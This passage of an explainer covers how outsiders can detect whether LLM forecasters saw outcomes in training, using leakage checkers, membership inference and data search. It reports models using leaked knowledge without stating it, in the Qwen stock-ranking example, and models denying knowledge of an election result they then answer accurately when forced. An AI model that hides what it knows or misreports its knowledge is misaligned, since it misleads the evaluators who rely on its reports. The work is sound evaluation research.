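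Zhang and colleagues tested three models on 1,942 questions that resolved before every model's cutoff and 827 that resolved after every cutoff. The table shows the leakage scores when the models had no search tool and were instructed to use only earlier information.

| Model | Resolved before every cutoff | Resolved after every cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 5.2% | 0.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
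| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.0% | 0.2% |

The later questions are a negative control, and their low scores mean the method rarely raises a false alarm. The researchers attribute the few false alarms to invented claims that happened to have later dates. A suspicious claim is therefore evidence of exposure only if it is true. The two sets of questions came from different sources, so the kind of question may explain some of the difference between the columns.

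### Knowledge that the model doesn't state

The method can only date what a model writes down, so models with low scores in the first column may still have used a lot of later knowledge. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, by Li and colleagues, the reasoning showed almost no sign of the leak.

Removing leaked claims from a model's explanation may not remove their influence on its forecast. Zhang and colleagues had a checker flag leaked claims and made the model write a new explanation without them. Qwen's leakage score fell from 5.2% to 1.6%, but its accuracy (one minus the Brier score) fell only from 80.5% to 79.9%. The leaked claims may never have mattered much, or the model may have kept using what it knew without mentioning it.

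The second explanation seems likely for one of their stock-market examples. They asked Qwen to rank five healthcare companies by their returns over the six months from 1 December 2019, before anyone outside China had heard of Covid-19. Its first answer cited the pandemic and Moderna's vaccine, and ranked the companies perfectly. After the checker removed the most explicit of these claims, the new ranking was still nearly perfect. The checker had let through vaguer remarks in the new answer, including one about a "vaccine development catalyst".

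Shapley values can also miss a leaked answer, because they divide up only the difference between the forecast made with all the claims and the forecast made with none. If the model learned the outcome in training, that can affect the forecast it makes with no claims, and the Shapley values don't attribute this effect to any claim. The prompt includes an instruction to rely only on the claims provided, but such instructions have often failed.

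If the model's reasoning includes a true and specific fact from after the forecast date, and no search tool or prompt could have supplied it, the question moves to "probably exposed". Reasoning without such facts doesn't change the verdict based on the dates.

### New questions with old answers

A question can also look contaminated when its outcome came after the cutoff. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied this in automated fact-checking, testing six models on 901 public claims from the last three months of 2025. The latest disclosed cutoff was August 2025, for GPT-5.2, but two of the models had no known cutoff.

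Each model wrote a fact-checking article about each claim from memory. The researchers extracted the evidence from that article and from the one by professional fact-checkers, paired up the most similar pieces, and divided the total similarity by the number of pieces in the professional article. They flagged a claim as potentially contaminated if it passed the threshold on three similarity measures. They flagged between 17.09% and 29.30% of the claims, depending on the model.

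Many of the flagged claims relied on older facts. One was about an English town cancelling its New Year's Eve fireworks to protect a walrus, which happened in 2022. Another was that Barron Trump had announced a 2028 run for the US Senate. That claim was new, but he was born in 2006 and senators must be at least 30, so a model could reject it without any news from 2025.

GPT-4o mini serves as a rough negative control. Its cutoff is October 2023, two years before the claims, so later training data can't explain why the test flagged 22.97% of them, more than for GPT-5.2. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, one of the models with no known cutoff, had the highest rate, and He and colleagues suggest that its training data may run into late 2025. That is possible, but its rate is only about six percentage points higher than GPT-4o mini's, and a more knowledgeable model would also match more of the older facts.

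With web search available, all six models were 5 to 11 percentage points more accurate on the flagged claims than on the other claims, and the difference was statistically significant for four of them. The difference for GPT-4o mini was 9.6 points, so a model can show a difference this large without knowledge from after the cutoff.

He and colleagues count such claims as contaminated because a fact-checking system is supposed to find new evidence, and it can skip that work by relying on what it already knows. In forecasting, however, facts that were public on the forecast date are fair evidence, even if they decide the question. A question like the one about Barron Trump is too easy to reveal much about forecasting skill, but the model hasn't seen information from after the forecast date.

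### Three invented questions

Suppose an outsider wants to backtest three models from different companies, without search tools, and finds the following dates.

| Model | Early date (disclosed cutoff) | Late date |
|---|---|---|
| A | 31 August 2025 | 15 January 2026 (release) |
| B | 31 December 2025 | 31 March 2026 (end of data collection) |
| C | 31 January 2026 | 20 May 2026 (release) |

**A well-covered election.** The question is whether the opposition will win a national election on 8 June 2025, and the forecast date is 1 May. The opposition trailed by ten points in the polls but won 131 of 240 seats. Models A, B and C gave it a 0.94, 0.97 and 0.88 probability of winning, while a similar model released in March 2025 gave 0.20. When asked for the result, A and B both answered 131 seats, and C answered that it had no information about the election.

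The question is probably exposed for all three models. The result was public almost three months before the earliest disclosed cutoff, and newspapers around the world reported it. A and B gave the exact seat count, which confirms their exposure. C's denial doesn't change the conclusion, because models that decline to answer often answer much more accurately when forced to choose. C's forecast of 0.88 is also hard to explain from the polls.

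**An obscure statistic.** The question is whether a small country's annual count of registered fishing boats will fall below 1,200. The forecast date is 1 February 2026. The fisheries ministry published the figure, 1,187, on 20 February in a report that hardly anyone read. The previous count was 1,203, and the number had been falling by about 15 a year. The three models give probabilities of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.93.

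Model A was on sale before the forecast date, so its training data probably doesn't contain the answer. For B and C, the figure was published after the disclosed cutoff but before the late date, well within a buffer of a few months. When prompted for the count, A and C both give 1,188, which is almost exactly right, and B gives no number. A can only have reached 1,188 by continuing the trend, and C could have done the same. C's higher probability could therefore come from training on the ministry's report or from greater confidence in the trend.

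The verdict for B and C is "undetermined", and more questioning is unlikely to change it. A correct detail that doesn't follow from the trend, such as the number of boats the ministry struck off for safety reasons, would change the verdict to "probably exposed", but no answer could change it to "probably clean". The outsider can leave the question out of the main results and report separately how much including it would change the scores.

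**An easy question.** The question is whether a country will hold a presidential election by 31 August 2026, with a forecast date of 1 June. The country's constitution sets the next election for 2028, and no early vote takes place. All three models gave this a probability of 0.02.

This question is probably clean for all three models, because each was complete before the forecast date, as long as nobody has changed the weights or put recent news in the prompt. A rule that flags confident, correct agreement would still flag it, but the agreement is no reason to doubt the dates. If clean models would all get such a question right 98% of the time, the likelihood ratio for exposure can't be higher than 1/0.98, or about 1.02. Agreement on clean questions is also normal, as in the Polymarket study by Li and colleagues, where the Claude models' errors were more alike on the later events. The question's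 weakness is instead that anyone who has read the constitution would get it right.

### What token probabilities would add

If a developer provides token probabilities, an outsider could try to resolve the "undetermined" cases with membership inference, which estimates whether a particular text was in the training data. The Min-K%++ score is one example. Membership inference has performed poorly on the kind of comparison needed here.

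*MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested five such scores on seven small models, using prompts about large US companies from 2019 to 2024. The test was whether the scores could pick out the models whose training data included a given date. The raw scores reached an AUC as high as 0.99, but this was because some models have higher scores than others on every text, whatever they remember. After the researchers adjusted for this, the AUC fell to between 0.487 and 0.537, about what guessing would give. Larger models memorize more, so the scores might work better on them.

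The researchers also found that a detector can look perfect without detecting anything. One of their combined scores included the distance between a prompt's date and the model's cutoff. Because they had used the same cutoff to define "seen in training", this part of the score matched the right answers exactly. An outsider who tests a detector on questions sorted by cutoff date has to exclude the date from the detector's inputs.

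Roy and colleagues cite two earlier studies that raised doubts about membership inference. Duan and colleagues found that it performs close to chance on pretraining data. Das and colleagues beat the leading methods on nine published test sets with techniques that did not use the model. This was possible because the texts inside and outside the training data differed in other ways. Forecasting questions from before and after a cutoff always differ at least in their dates.

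Post-training can hide the signal too. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on half the questions from six benchmarks, with worked answers. The best of ten detectors could then distinguish those questions from the other half with an average AUC of 0.89. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and is a standard way to train reasoning models. This made the detectors less accurate, and longer training reduced their accuracy further.

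Most of the benefit of the contamination remained after reinforcement learning on other questions. The contaminated model averaged 45.6% on the benchmarks, compared with 40.5% for a model that had never seen them. When Wang and colleagues instead contaminated a reasoning model in the last step of its training, almost every detector did little better than guessing. These were mathematics and science questions, and news stories in pretraining data may leave different traces. Still, a low membership score from a modern reasoning model is poor evidence that the model hasn't seen a text.

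### Searching the training data

Searching the training data is more direct. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its Olmo 3 models, so anyone can search it for reports of an outcome. The result is weak evidence about a commercial model trained on different data, but researchers can use Olmo 3 to check the procedure's conclusions against the actual training data.

When a model's training data is unpublished, outsiders can search a likely source of that data. In *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, Li, Guerin and Lin (2023) looked for the questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks in the Common Crawl archive. They filled in the correct answer to each question, searched for the resulting sentence with Bing, and checked whether the archive included the matching pages. They found between 1.1% and 45.8% of the questions, depending on the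 benchmark.

A match of this kind shows that the text was available, not that a particular developer used it or that the model learned from it. Models did up to 14% better on matched questions in one benchmark, but hardly any better in another.

The developer could search the training data, or let an outside auditor search it and publish only the number of matches for each question. Such searches have often been incomplete. According to Li and colleagues, OpenAI's contamination study for GPT-4 covered the pretraining data but not the later fine-tuning, and Meta reported results for only two of the more than 20 benchmarks it used for Llama 2. Developers may also judge a benchmark as a whole, which doesn't help with a single question. For example, Kadam (2026) reports in *Beyond Passing Tests* that OpenAI stopped using the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because it "is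 increasingly contaminated".

Even a complete search can miss an outcome. Li and colleagues found that exact matching missed texts with small changes in wording, so they also accepted close matches. But a news report may answer a forecasting question without sharing a sentence with it. For example, a report that "the prime minister packed her bags on Friday" answers a question about her resignation without using the word "resignation". The search would therefore have to use names, dates and figures from the event, in every language in which people wrote about it.

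Indirect evidence is even harder to find, because the searcher has to think of what to look for. In the fishing-boat example, a search for "1,187" would find the ministry's report but not a table listing the boats port by port. A model trained on that table could still have learned enough to answer the question.
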